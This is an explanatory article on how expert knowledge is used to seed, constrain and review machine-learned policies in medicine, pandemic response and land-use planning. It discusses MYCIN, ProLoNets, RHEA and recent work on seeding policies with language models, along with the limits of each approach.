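# Expert Knowledge in Machine-Learned Policies: Seeding, Constraining and Reviewing Them in Health and Safety

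## What experts know and where it can enter a learned policy

A machine-learned policy is a rule for action that a computer works out from data or simulated experience. Given a situation, it returns an action, such as a dose of a drug, a setting for a valve, or an order to evacuate a district. Doctors, engineers and emergency planners already know a lot about these choices, but much of what they know is never recorded in the data. A hospital record shows that a doctor withheld a drug, but often not why. People who build learned policies therefore try to add expert knowledge in other ways, and they have to decide which knowledge to ask for, where to put it, and how far the policy may depart from it.

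### State, action, reward and policy

The usual terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from the rewards that follow actions, whether in the world, in a simulator or in records of past decisions. An invented example, whose numbers have no medical authority, illustrates these terms. A patient in intensive care has low blood pressure, and once an hour someone must decide how much fluid to give through a drip.

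The *state* is what the decision-maker knows at that hour: the blood pressure, the urine output, the fluid given so far, and whether the patient has heart failure. The *action* is one of four doses: nothing, 250 ml, 500 ml or a litre. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows, say +1 for every hour the pressure stays above 65 and −5 if fluid collects in the lungs. A *policy* maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A crude but complete policy is "Give 500 ml if the pressure is below 65 and there is no heart failure, otherwise give nothing."

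Over a 24-hour stay, the learner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₄], where rₜ is the reward in hour t. The total covers the whole stay because a litre of fluid may raise blood pressure now but cause fluid to build up in the lungs six hours later.

### Why a good predictor can give bad decisions

Much medical machine learning produces only a predictor, which estimates the chance that a patient will die or have a heart attack. A predictor becomes a policy when somebody attaches a threshold to it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) expresses this policy as a rule to treat the patient if f(x) > λ and not otherwise, where f(x) is the predicted chance of the outcome and λ is the threshold.

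Suppose that in the fluid records doctors gave the largest doses to the sickest patients, who also died most often. A model with the dose among its inputs will associate large doses with death. That association is correct as a prediction, but withholding fluid because of it could kill people. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives a real case of the same pattern, from a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk built on the records of more than 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but she should not stop taking her tablets on that account. The likely explanation is what statisticians call confounding: earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the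 medication and also raised the risk.

Leaving the treatment out of the model does not help much, because the model then predicts what happens to patients under the care they used to get. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a model of death from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them intensively. A hospital that sent these patients home because of their low scores would withhold the treatment that had made the scores low.

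Nor does watching the model's accuracy after it goes into use reliably expose the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy and decides to keep it for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the wrong people. The patients who lost out die sooner still, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model's AUC can go up. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

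Their mathematical result covers a simplified setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past practice of treating everybody or nobody. In that setting, harm depends on whether the treatment helps the group whose treatment changes, not on the model's accuracy on past data. They also show that a model whose stated risks match the observed frequencies both before and after it goes into use has changed nothing, and so did not help with decisions. Official endorsement offers little protection. According to *From algorithms to action* (2022), a model can pass the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for risk models and be accurate in validation, yet cause harm in use.

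Making a decision requires an estimate of the outcome under each available action, which van Geloven and colleagues call "predictions under interventions". Ordinary predictive methods can produce these estimates from randomised trial data. Estimates from ordinary records also require assumptions about why each patient received the treatment they did, and the obvious people to ask are those who made the decisions. Reinforcement learning from records is designed to learn a policy, but its estimates of what each action does can also be wrong if the records leave out the doctors' reasons.

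### MYCIN and the cost of writing everything down

One way to avoid misreading the data is to take all the knowledge from experts, and for a while that was the leading idea. MYCIN, a program begun at Stanford in 1972, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for an infection. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes how the program kept its medical knowledge in if-then rules, separate from the "inference engine" that chained them together. *Knowledge Engineering* reproduces one rule, which is roughly that if the organism is a gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.9.

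Getting such rules out of people was slow. A doctor told a programmer, the "knowledge engineer", what to add or change. The engineer edited the rules and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. They discussed any failures, then the doctor tried new cases until another fault turned up and they repeated the process. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, wrote that this kind of interviewing typically produced a few rules per person per day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. At three rules a day, one person would need 333 working days, well over a year, to produce a thousand rules.

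More hours would not have solved every problem. The MYCIN team wrote in *Major Lessons from This Work* that they had no tools for reaching a consensus when experts used different concepts, and that the best arrangement they found was to appoint one person "czar" of the rules. Their attempts to do without the knowledge engineer largely failed, and they called knowledge acquisition the "critical bottleneck" in building such systems. Although studies had found MYCIN's decisions excellent, it was never tried on the wards, and the team retired its infectious-disease rules in 1978. A consultation also required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, which few doctors wanted to do.

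Quinlan's alternative was to learn the rules from examples. His program ID3 takes a set of cases with known answers and builds a decision tree, choosing the most informative attribute at each branch. This removes most of the interviewing, but the result depends on the examples. Quinlan noted that historical records may omit uncommon cases, whereas an expert who assembles a teaching set can deliberately include them. Most work on expert knowledge in learned policies falls between MYCIN and pure learning from data. Experts supply a modest amount of knowledge, ideally what the data lack, and the rest is left to the learner.

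### The forms expert knowledge takes

Park, Megahed and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models*, define an expert's judgment as an insight that nobody has formally defined and that the available data do not statistically explain. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, since plenty of what experts know is in textbooks. But it picks out the knowledge most worth adding, because a competent learner will find whatever the data already show clearly.

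If-then rules like MYCIN's are the most familiar form of expert knowledge. They are easy to read but can hide how sure anyone is of them. MYCIN stored "All *E. coli* are gram-negative rods", which is true by definition, in the same format as "Drugs given by mouth are less reliable in children than injections", which is a rule of thumb. *Major Lessons from This Work* lists this among the weaknesses of the design. The distinction matters when turning an expert's rules into limits on a policy, because a definition can safely be absolute but a rule of thumb usually can't.

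An expert often can't give a rule but knows the direction of an effect, such as that one quantity should fall as another rises. Park and colleagues give an example from bidding for IT contracts, where experienced salespeople hold that a higher price lowers the chance of winning. The predictions of a model that was more than 90% accurate on unseen deals followed this pattern at ordinary prices. At higher prices, which were missing from its training data, the predicted chance of winning fluctuated or even rose. The salespeople could not have forecast individual deals as well as the model did, but they knew how the chance of winning should change at prices where the model had no data to learn from.

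Expert knowledge can also take the form of forbidden actions, such as MYCIN's well-known rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, used this rule to show how much a rule leaves out. It omits that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, and that people mind having discoloured teeth. The rule alone therefore gives a program no way to determine when to break it, for instance for a child with a deadly infection that no other drug will treat, or how exact the cut-off is (Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, gives the age as seven). Asking experts does not always recover the reason, since Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

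Experts' goals are hard to elicit. Recommending an action requires knowing how good or bad each outcome would be, as well as how likely it is, and MYCIN's certainty numbers mixed the two. Its recommendation to treat for *Streptococcus*, for example, reflected both the likelihood of the infection and the danger of leaving it untreated. The designers would have preferred separate numbers, but *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that separating them required more precision than the infectious-disease experts were willing or able to supply.

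Lastly, experts can judge particular cases, for example by saying that a recommendation is wrong for a given patient. The MYCIN team found that an expert criticised the rules more easily when discussing a specific case than in the abstract. A judgment on one case is easy to get, but someone still has to work out what it implies for all the others.

### Four points of entry

In the fluids example a doctor could contribute at four points.

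The doctor could supply the starting policy, which is called *seeding*. The learner then begins with "500 ml if the pressure is below 65 and there is no heart failure" rather than with random doses. It may later change this rule, perhaps by giving less to patients who have already had several litres, or discard it.

The doctor could set limits, such as "never more than 250 ml in an hour to a patient with heart failure". Such a *constraint* is hard if the policy can never break it and soft if the policy is only penalized for breaking it. A limit can also apply to what the model may learn, as in "the dose must never increase as heart failure worsens".

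The doctor could write the reward. With +1 for a good hour and −5 for fluid in the lungs, one episode of fluid cancels five good hours. A doctor who thinks it should cancel twenty would set the penalty at −20 and will get a more cautious policy from the same data. The doctor might also add a small bonus when urine output recovers, so that the learner gets some feedback before the final outcome is known. Adding such bonuses or penalties is called *reward shaping*.

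The doctor could also check the result. In *review*, people with domain knowledge inspect the policy's rules or recommendations and accept, edit or reject them. *Validation* uses data, simulation, proof or trials to test whether the policy does what it should where it will be used. Suppose the learned policy gives no fluid to patients with the lowest pressures. A doctor reviewing the policy might recognise that it does this because many of those patients in the records were dying and the staff had stopped treatment.

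The same piece of knowledge can often enter a policy at any of four points. Caution about heart failure, for example, could be part of the starting rule, a hard limit, a penalty in the reward or an item on the reviewer's list. The choice determines what happens when the knowledge and the data disagree. The learner can abandon a starting rule or trade a penalty against other gains, but it has to obey a hard limit even where the limit is mistaken, which is one way expert knowledge can hinder learning. A reviewer's knowledge affects the policy only once the reviewer notices a fault in it.

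In *imitation learning*, by contrast, experts supply only demonstrations. The learner gets pairs of states and actions, such as a patient's condition and the dose given, and fits a policy that reproduces the experts' choices. Demonstrations are convenient because doctors produce them in the course of their work, but they don't specify the goal or what is forbidden. If no doctor in the records ever gave a litre of fluid to a patient with heart failure, the records don't show whether this was prohibited or the occasion never came up. The learner also copies the experts' bad habits. A builder can use demonstrations to produce a starting policy and then improve it with reinforcement learning, but the method is then no longer pure imitation.

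### From a remark to a change in the model

Experts usually express what they know in words, which someone has to translate into mathematics. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) classifies the ways of doing this for supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers. Training chooses the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, from an allowed set Θ to minimize the total error on the dataset D, where a loss function L measures the error on each example. Expert feedback can therefore change the data D, the loss L or the allowed parameters Θ. Each of these changes can come from domain-level feedback, which is a general statement about how the model should behave, or from observation-level feedback, which concerns particular cases, giving six combinations in all.

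In one of their examples, a public official says that the model's estimate of the chance of funding should rise with the population figure in a funding proposal. The modeller can add or remove examples until the data show that pattern, add a penalty to the loss, or restrict the search to models in Θ that satisfy the official's statement. The penalty changes the loss from L to L + λR, where R measures how badly the model violates the statement and λ sets how much the violation counts. Changing the data or adding a penalty pushes the model toward the pattern but may not produce it, while restricting Θ guarantees it.

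Some remarks are harder to place than others. Chen and colleagues imagine a lawyer commenting on a model that predicts reoffending. If the lawyer says that the data contain too few people from a minority group, the modeller can collect more data on that group or give its existing records more weight. If the lawyer says that some factor usually matters little, the modeller can generate data in which that factor is unrelated to the outcome, or penalise the model for responding to it. But if the lawyer has only "a general sense of what the model should not do", the modeller has nothing to implement yet. The modeller might then ask the lawyer questions about pairs of cases and infer a constraint from the answers, or let the lawyer edit the model directly if it is simple enough. Some feedback has no place in the scheme, such as the view that nobody should use a model for this purpose.

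Chen and colleagues do not cover reinforcement learning, but most of their scheme applies to it. Records or a simulator replace the dataset, the reward serves much of the purpose of the loss, and the set of policies the learner may choose from corresponds to Θ. None of the three updates corresponds to a *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces a forbidden action just before the policy carries it out. In the fluids example, a shield would cut a 500 ml order for a patient with heart failure to 250 ml without changing the learned policy.

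## Starting a policy from experts' own rules

A learner that starts with no knowledge has to try actions more or less at random until some of them work. Nobody would allow that on a ward, and even in a simulator it can take so long that the learner never finds a good policy. Starting from an expert's rules avoids this, but if-then rules are hard to improve with reinforcement learning, which usually makes many small changes to a policy's numerical parameters. A rule like "500 ml if the pressure is below 65 and there is no heart failure" switches abruptly between actions, so somebody has to rewrite it as a function that gives roughly the same advice but shifts gradually as its parameters change.

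The basic technique is decades old. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) described KBANN, a program that translated if-then rules into a neural network, a set of simple units joined by weighted links. Each conclusion in the rules became a unit and each condition became a link leading into it, with weights that made the untrained network give the same answers as the rules. The program also added links of almost zero weight where the rules had none, so that training on labelled examples could bring in factors the expert had left out. On two DNA-analysis problems, the trained networks classified new examples better than a range of methods that learned from examples alone, and the rules still helped when they contained a good deal of misinformation. However, KBANN needed examples with known right answers, which are seldom available for learning a treatment policy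 because the records show what followed the dose the doctor gave, not which dose would have been best.

### A decision tree that can learn

Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to policies that learn from reward. They published the final version in 2021. In their method, ProLoNets (short for "propositional logic nets"), an expert writes a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, and a program converts the tree into a network.

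Each test becomes a node with the output

D = σ[α(w·x − c)]

Here x is the list of features that describe the state, w is a list of weights with one entry per feature, and c is the threshold. For a test on one feature, the program sets that feature's weight to 1 and the rest to 0. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so D is the degree to which the test comes out true. α controls how sharp the test is. When α is very large, the result is nearly a yes or no. When α = 0, every test comes out at 0.5, so the expert's tests no longer affect the choice.

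Each end point of the tree, or leaf, becomes a list of action weights, with 1 for the action the expert chose and 0 for the others. To pick an action, the network multiplies the node outputs along the path to each leaf, using D for a yes and 1 − D for a no. It then multiplies each leaf's action weights by that leaf's product and adds up the results for each action.

Silva and Gombolay give an example from cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The expert's only rule is to move left if the cart is right of centre and right otherwise. Position is the first of four features and the centre is at 0, so w = [1, 0, 0, 0] and c = 0. In the state [2, 1, 0, 3], the cart is 2 units right of centre, so with α = 1, D = σ(2) = 0.88. The "left" leaf is [1, 0] and the "right" leaf is [0, 1], so the output is 0.88 × [1, 0] + 0.12 × [0,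 1] = [0.88, 0.12], and the policy moves left with probability 0.88.

That answer leaves out a step described in the main text, where they pass the sums through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities by raising e to each number and dividing by the total. For 0.88 and 0.12 this gives 2.41/(2.41 + 1.13), so the policy would move left with probability 0.68 and right with 0.32. The algorithm in their appendix has no softmax. The discrepancy grows with the number of actions. In their largest experiment, which had 44, a softmax over a single 1 and forty-three 0s would give the expert's chosen action a probability of only 6%.

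Even without the softmax, the network initially only approximates the expert's rule. Suppose a builder converts the fluids rule using two tests, "is the pressure above 65?" and "does the patient have heart failure?", where heart failure is a feature equal to 1 or 0 and the threshold is 0.5. Suppose also that α is 1, the starting value that Silva and Gombolay used in every task. Under the doctor's rule, a patient with a pressure of 64 and heart failure should get no fluid. In the network, the pressure counts as low to the degree σ(1) = 0.73, and heart failure counts as absent to the degree 1 − σ(0.5) = 0.38. The policy therefore gives this patient 500 ml with probability 0.73 × 0.38 = 0.28. Raising α to 10 brings the probability below 1%. Some of this imprecision is deliberate, since it lets the learner try alternatives to the expert's choice. But it also means that the policy can break the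 expert's rule even before any learning, so seeding can't replace a constraint.

ProLoNets are then trained with a policy-gradient method, which tries actions and adjusts the policy to make those that brought more reward than expected more likely. Training can change every weight, threshold, α and leaf. In the fluids example, the threshold might fall from 65 to 62, or the leaf for "nothing" might gain some weight on 250 ml. Because w has an entry for every feature, a test that began with blood pressure alone can also come to depend on urine output.

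A tree with three tests can only express simple policies, however long it trains, so Silva and Gombolay let it grow. The learner keeps a shallow copy of the policy, which holds the expert's rules, and a deeper copy, in which a new random test with two random leaves replaces each original leaf. It acts on the shallow copy but updates both after each episode (one complete run of the task). It then compares the entropy of the leaves, which measures how evenly each leaf spreads probability across the actions. If an original leaf's entropy exceeds the combined entropy of the two deeper leaves by a set margin, the learner replaces that leaf in the shallow copy with the deeper branch.

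In their example, a leaf has settled at [0.5, 0.5], so it gives no guidance. The deeper copy has learned a test that separates the cases into [0.9, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.9], and the learner adopts it. This example would narrowly miss the margin of 0.1 used in their experiments, because the undecided leaf has an entropy of 1 bit and the two deeper leaves total 0.94 bits, a difference of only 0.06.

### How much the seeds were worth

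One of the two researchers wrote the seed rules for four games and control tasks. The hardest was a simplified StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and attack. The state had 193 features. The seed rules checked a few priorities, such as defending and scouting, and then followed a set order for producing buildings and units. The win rates against the game's built-in opponents were as follows:

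| Opponent | Seed before training | Seed after training | All other learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% | 0% |

The other learners included ordinary neural networks and two that had access to the same rules. One of these imitated the rules for its first 1,000 episodes and then switched to reinforcement learning. The other took its network's structure from the expert's tree but had to learn the tests itself. After 5,000 episodes, none had won a game against the easiest opponent. Learners moved up a level only after winning more than 80% of their games, so their zeros against harder opponents add little evidence.

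The gap probably arose because a learner that never wins gets almost no useful feedback, while rules that win one game in ten provide some wins to learn from. The seed didn't have to be good. In cart-pole, where a run of 500 steps counts as solved, the longest run that Silva and Gombolay saw from the untrained rules was about 80 steps. However, they gave the StarCraft learner extra help by undoing any update that they found had lowered its chance of winning. That is easy in a game but much harder with patients, since every check requires more trials of a policy that may have got worse.

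Their wildfire study is closer to emergency planning and used seeds from other people. Fifteen participants, mostly computer science students, wrote rules for two simulated drones that had to stay close to two spreading fires. The score was the negative of the distance between drones and fires, so scores nearer zero are better. Before training, the participants' policies had a median score of −23, against −87 for a random start. Training improved these medians to −7.9 and −52, so the participants' rules did better untrained than the random start did after full training. However, the participants built their rules from ready-made checks such as "Fire 1 is to my west", so the designers had already decided which features mattered. An emergency planner who had to write rules without such checks would have a harder job.

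Silva and Gombolay also tested the effect of a wrong seed by flipping the signs of a random share of its weights, thresholds and leaf values and then training as usual. The table gives the average cumulative reward in thousands. In the StarCraft mini-game, three soldiers hunt for enemies on a map they can only partly see.

| Task | Correct seed | 5% mistakes | 10% mistakes | 15% mistakes | Random start |
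|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 449 ± 15 | 426 ± 30 | 369 ± 28 | 424 ± 29 | 401 ± 26 |
| Lunar lander | 86 ± 33 | 50 ± 22 | 45 ± 22 | 45 ± 22 | 55 ± 19 |
| StarCraft mini-game | 8.9 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.1 | 5.9 ± 1.2 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | −1.3 ± 0.6 |

From these results they conclude that the method is "robust to sub-optimal initialization" in cart-pole and lunar lander. The scores for lunar lander, in which a program fires engines to land a small craft gently, don't support this. Seeds with mistakes scored 45 to 50, while a random start scored 55. The ranges overlap, so the faulty seeds may not have been worse than a random start, but there is no sign that they were better, and they had none of the correct seed's advantage. Cart-pole is too easy to test the claim, since every random starting network they tried solved it.

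The mini-game gives the strongest evidence that seeding is robust to mistakes. Mistakes in the seed reduced the reward by roughly a third to a half, but a faulty seed still did far better than a random start, which ended with a negative reward. A partly wrong seed therefore seems worth having when the learner would otherwise fail to learn. When a random start learns reasonably well, a few mistakes can cancel the benefit of seeding.

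Random sign flips are also a poor imitation of experts' mistakes. A doctor who is wrong about fluids is more likely to use one plausible threshold that suits younger patients but harms older ones. The experiment doesn't include errors like that, which could be harder to unlearn because the rule works most of the time.

Dynamic growth also mattered in some tasks. On lunar lander, a correct seed without it scored only 49, while in the mini-game it made almost no difference (8.9 with growth and 8.8 without). Bigger seeds weren't reliably better. In the full StarCraft game, Silva and Gombolay noticed that seeds with too many parameters often deteriorated quickly, presumably because many small changes added up to a large one.

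### Combining the policies of many experts

ProLoNets start from one person's tree. Public policy usually involves many experts who disagree, and appointing a czar, as the MYCIN team did, discards most of what the others know. In *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*, Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping all the experts' policies and combining them through a search process. Their method, RHEA (Realizing Human Expertise through AI), has four steps.

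In the *Define* step, the organisers specify the policy's inputs, the actions it can choose and the outcomes that count. They also need a surrogate model, φ, that predicts the outcomes of any proposed action. Normally at least two outcomes conflict, such as infections and the burden of restrictions, so the aim is to find a Pareto front, a set of policies for which no outcome can be improved without making another worse.

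In the *Gather* step, experts submit policies in any form the organisers can run, from a few decision rules to an epidemiological model.

*Distill.* A program trains one neural network to copy each submission. This puts all the policies into a common form, because there is no obvious way to cross a set of decision rules with an epidemiological model, but two networks with the same layout can exchange weights. For the expert policy πᵢ, training looks for the parameters θᵢ of a network π̂ᵢ that minimise

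(1/n) Σⱼ ‖πᵢ(qⱼ) − π̂ᵢ(κ(qⱼ, πᵢ(qⱼ), φ); θᵢ)‖₁

Each query qⱼ is a situation, such as a region and a range of dates, and n is the number of queries. The function κ converts the query into the inputs the network needs, including case numbers that the surrogate predicts under the expert's policy. The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. If the expert's policy sets school closures at level 3 on some day and the network sets them at level 2, that adds 1 to the error for that query.

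In the *Evolve* step, the copies become the first generation of an evolutionary search. In each generation, the program creates new policies by mixing the weights of two parents (crossover) and making small random changes (mutation). The surrogate scores them, and the policies with the best trade-offs go on to the next generation. Instead of networks, a builder can also evolve sets of rules, which people can read and edit.

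Meyerson and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented problem that has seven situations and ten measures, a₁ to a₁₀. Each measure costs 1, and the benefit depends on the exact combination. One specialist prescribes a₁ and a₂ in situation 1, for a benefit of 1. Another specialist prescribes a₃, a₄ and a₅ in situation 2, also for a benefit of 1. A generalist prescribes a₇ to a₁₀ in every situation and gets a benefit of 1 at the higher cost of 4.

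Combining the specialists' ideas can produce much better policies. In situation 1, measures a₁ to a₅ together bring a benefit of 2, and adding a₆ raises it to 3. In situation 2, a₁ to a₆ bring a benefit of 4, and dropping a₅, which a₆ makes redundant, raises it to 5 and saves money. But nearly every other combination has a benefit of 0. If a search starts from a₁ and a₂ and adds one measure at a time, the benefit immediately falls to 0, which gives the search no basis for continuing. Crossover can join the two specialists' lists in one step, and mutation can then add a₆ or drop a₅.

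RHEA found the complete Pareto front in every trial. Evolution from random policies didn't find it reliably even with ten measures, and did worse as the number of measures grew. A method that only chooses which expert to follow in each situation can't find it, because no expert prescribes a₁ to a₅ together. Meyerson and colleagues designed the benefit function so that the experts' lists would be parts of the answer. The example shows how recombination can help, but real experts' knowledge may not combine so neatly.

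The real-world test used the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, a competition held in 2020 and 2021. Entrants had to write policies that set 12 measures against COVID-19, including school closures, mask rules and limits on gatherings, for each day of a 90-day period. The policies had to work for 235 countries and regions and keep both cases and the stringency of the restrictions low. A single region has about 10⁶²⁰ possible schedules, too many to try them all. Teams from 23 countries, 102 in total, submitted 169 policies.

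After the competition, Meyerson and colleagues distilled each of the 169 policies using 212,400 input-output pairs. They then evolved the distilled copies for 100 generations and repeated the whole run 10 times. For comparison, they also evolved policies from random networks and scored the copies without evolving them. The unevolved copies did much better than random networks. Evolution from the copies found better policies for about 75% of the trade-offs on the copies' Pareto front. Evolution from random networks sometimes beat the copies too, but much less often.

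The search also recorded each policy's ancestors, so Meyerson and colleagues could work out how much each team contributed to the final front. Teams with high-scoring policies tended to contribute more, but some teams with unimpressive scores contributed a great deal, and did so consistently across runs. This is a practical argument against screening experts by how well their own policies perform, because a policy that is mediocre overall may contain one good idea that the others lack.

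### When one model both guides and judges

The 75% figure has a serious problem because the same surrogate model both guided the evolution and produced the final scores. The policies therefore had 100 generations to adapt to that model, including its mistakes.

Suppose a search compares 100 equally good policies. The surrogate's score for each policy is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cases a day. The search picks the policy with the best score. On average, that policy will look about 25 cases a day better than it is, because it had the most favorable error. Scoring it again on the same surrogate would reproduce the same error, but a second model with unrelated errors would show, on average, no advantage over the others. Real policies in an evolving population resemble each other, so their errors aren't independent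 and the exact figure would differ, but the bias is in the same direction.

The bias affects some comparisons in the pandemic experiment more than others. Evolution from random networks had the same opportunity to exploit the surrogate as evolution from the experts' policies, so the advantage of seeding over starting from scratch is fairly credible, at least as a finding about search. The advantage over the experts' own policies is more doubtful, because the distilled copies of those policies had not been evolved with feedback from the surrogate.

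The predictor is also likely to make larger errors on the evolved schedules, because it learned from what governments did and had few similar examples. The evolved schedules used fewer measures than the experts' submissions, changed them more often and followed weekly cycles more strongly, in some cases going beyond anything the experts had proposed. These may still be good ideas, and Portugal and France did use weekly cycles for a time.

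Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate's errors can accumulate over time when people apply its policies in the real world, and they recommend adding estimates of uncertainty and having people check for glaring errors. They also treated every measure as equally costly, so one level of school closure counted the same as one level of public information campaign. Governments would assign different costs, which would change which policies look best. The experiment supports starting a search from experts' policies, but it doesn't establish that the resulting policies would have prevented infections.

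### Two seeds for land-use planning

A related study suggests that a search may need little expert input. Young, Francon and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution*, evolved policies that recommend how to change an area's land use, for instance from crops to forest. The two goals were to reduce long-term carbon emissions and to change as little land as possible.

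Young and colleagues seeded the search with two networks, one that left all land as it was and one that converted as much as possible to forest. Without these seeds, evolution missed half of the Pareto front, even with 10 runs combined. The missing half contained the policies that make small changes, which a government is most likely to adopt. With the seeds, evolution beat a strong hand-written rule that first converts the land with the highest carbon emissions. Adding 19 more seeds that copied this rule at different levels of change did not significantly improve the results.

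"Change nothing" was the more valuable seed, even though it hardly seems like expertise. It was an ancestor of 94% of the policies on the final front and made up over 30% of their ancestry on average. A random network almost never leaves land unchanged, because its outputs would have to match the current percentages of crops, pasture and forest in every location. For a medical policy, the analogous seed would be "carry on with the present treatment". However, the result comes from one task with two goals, and a problem in which good policies don't lie between two obvious extremes might need many more seeds.

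The study also shows that the surrogate with the lowest average error is not always the best one to guide a search. Young and colleagues trained theirs on the output of BLUE, a simulation of carbon emissions that was too slow to run during the search. On held-out data from around the world, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) had a smaller average error than a neural network, at 0.045 against 0.050 tonnes of carbon per hectare. But the random forest predicted small effects even for very large changes in land use, which were rare in the historical data. Many candidate policies propose large changes, so Young and colleagues chose the neural network.

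The neural network overestimated the carbon that farming some deserts and parts of Siberia would release. This error probably did no harm, since the policies could not change land that people had never disturbed. Running BLUE itself on a few of the finished policies would be a natural way to look for any errors that did matter.

Averages can also hide local results from planners. Young and colleagues examined one evolved policy that beat the hand-written rule on both goals when averaged over all locations. In individual locations, it beat the rule on both goals in only 1 of 24,204 cases. It achieved its good average by making very large changes in a few places where they would have the most effect. That may be an excellent plan for the climate, but farmers in those places would have reason to object.

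### Seeding in 2026

In these earlier methods, people wrote the seed as a tree or a program. Language models have since made it possible to start from an ordinary explanation. *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (Zhu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a language model to turn an expert's instructions into the structure of a policy, then uses the expert's demonstrations to set its parameters. The language model lists the relevant quantities, plans how they depend on each other and writes a short program with adjustable parameters. In a car-racing simulator, for example, an expert explained that the car should steer less sharply at higher speeds, and the language model's program multiplied the steering by (1 − speed), where 1 is the top of the speed scale.

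On lunar lander, the resulting policy had only 15 parameters. Trained on the same demonstrations, it had a success rate more than 20% higher than a neural network of similar size, and at least 7% higher than a network with 25 times as many parameters. With starting values from the language model, the policy landed successfully 89% of the time, about as often as the program that had produced the demonstrations. With random starting values, it landed successfully 70% of the time, and results varied far more between runs. Zhu found that the starting values didn't have to be accurate as long as they had the right sign, such as a negative weight for a quantity that should reduce steering. An expert who knows only the direction of an effect can therefore provide a useful seed.

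Zhu also ran a study with 34 people, most of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Half of them taught a simulated car through demonstrations alone, and the other half could also give instructions in their own words. The two groups' cars reached similar speeds on the training track, but the group that gave instructions needed 44% less demonstration data, and its cars were faster on new tracks. The results were worse when Zhu had the language model write a policy structure without the participants' instructions, so the improvement depended on those instructions as well as on the model's existing information about driving.

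Training can reverse the sign of a weight that started out correct. In a pilot test, the language model included a weight that was meant to damp the car's wobble by steering against its rotation, so it should have been negative. But in the demonstrations the driver steered left while the car was rotating left, as anyone does in a bend, so training made the weight positive and the car wobbled more. This is the same kind of error as the one that made the blood-pressure tablets appear to raise the risk of heart disease. Zhu concludes that the human teacher has to watch the learning process closely and work out the cause when a policy performs badly. The approach also depends on knowledge that people can put into words, which excludes much of what a skilled clinician does by feel.

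Zhu's policies learn by imitation, and the thesis leaves reinforcement learning to future work. Other papers from late 2026 examine what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a seeded policy, and their results are mixed. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026), on the scheduling of power stations, describes a recurring problem in which further learning damages a good initial policy. The learner judges an action by comparing the reward with an estimate of the reward to expect. An expert's rules supply actions but not these estimates, which are unreliable at first, so early updates can push the policy away from rules that were working. ProLoNets had this weakness because Silva and Gombolay asked people for policies but not for estimates of value. One defence is to undo harmful updates, as they did in StarCraft. Another is to limit how far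 the policy can move while the estimates are still poor.

In other cases the seed survives but stops being useful. *Organize Primitives into Semantic Parts* (2026) studies how to divide three-dimensional shapes, such as furniture, into meaningful parts by merging small pieces. It reports a test with a simple expert program that always made the merge with the largest immediate gain. A learner that began by copying this program earned much higher rewards at first, but an unseeded learner caught up. On test shapes the seeded learner scored slightly lower, at 0.417 against 0.428 on a measure of overlap with the correct parts. The seed had narrowed the learner's early exploration without leading to a better policy. The unseeded learner could find good merges unaided, so this case is more like cart-pole than StarCraft.

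A seed can also make a learner look better in training than it is. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) tested this with language-model agents, comparing reinforcement learning from an untouched model with reinforcement learning from a model that had first copied a stronger model's solutions. The copying raised the reward on training tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. The paper suggests that the model had picked up patterns specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then amplified. A model first trained on written critiques did about 5% better on new tasks than either of the others. This was a single case study with one small model, but it is a good reason to judge a seed on situations that were not used to create it.

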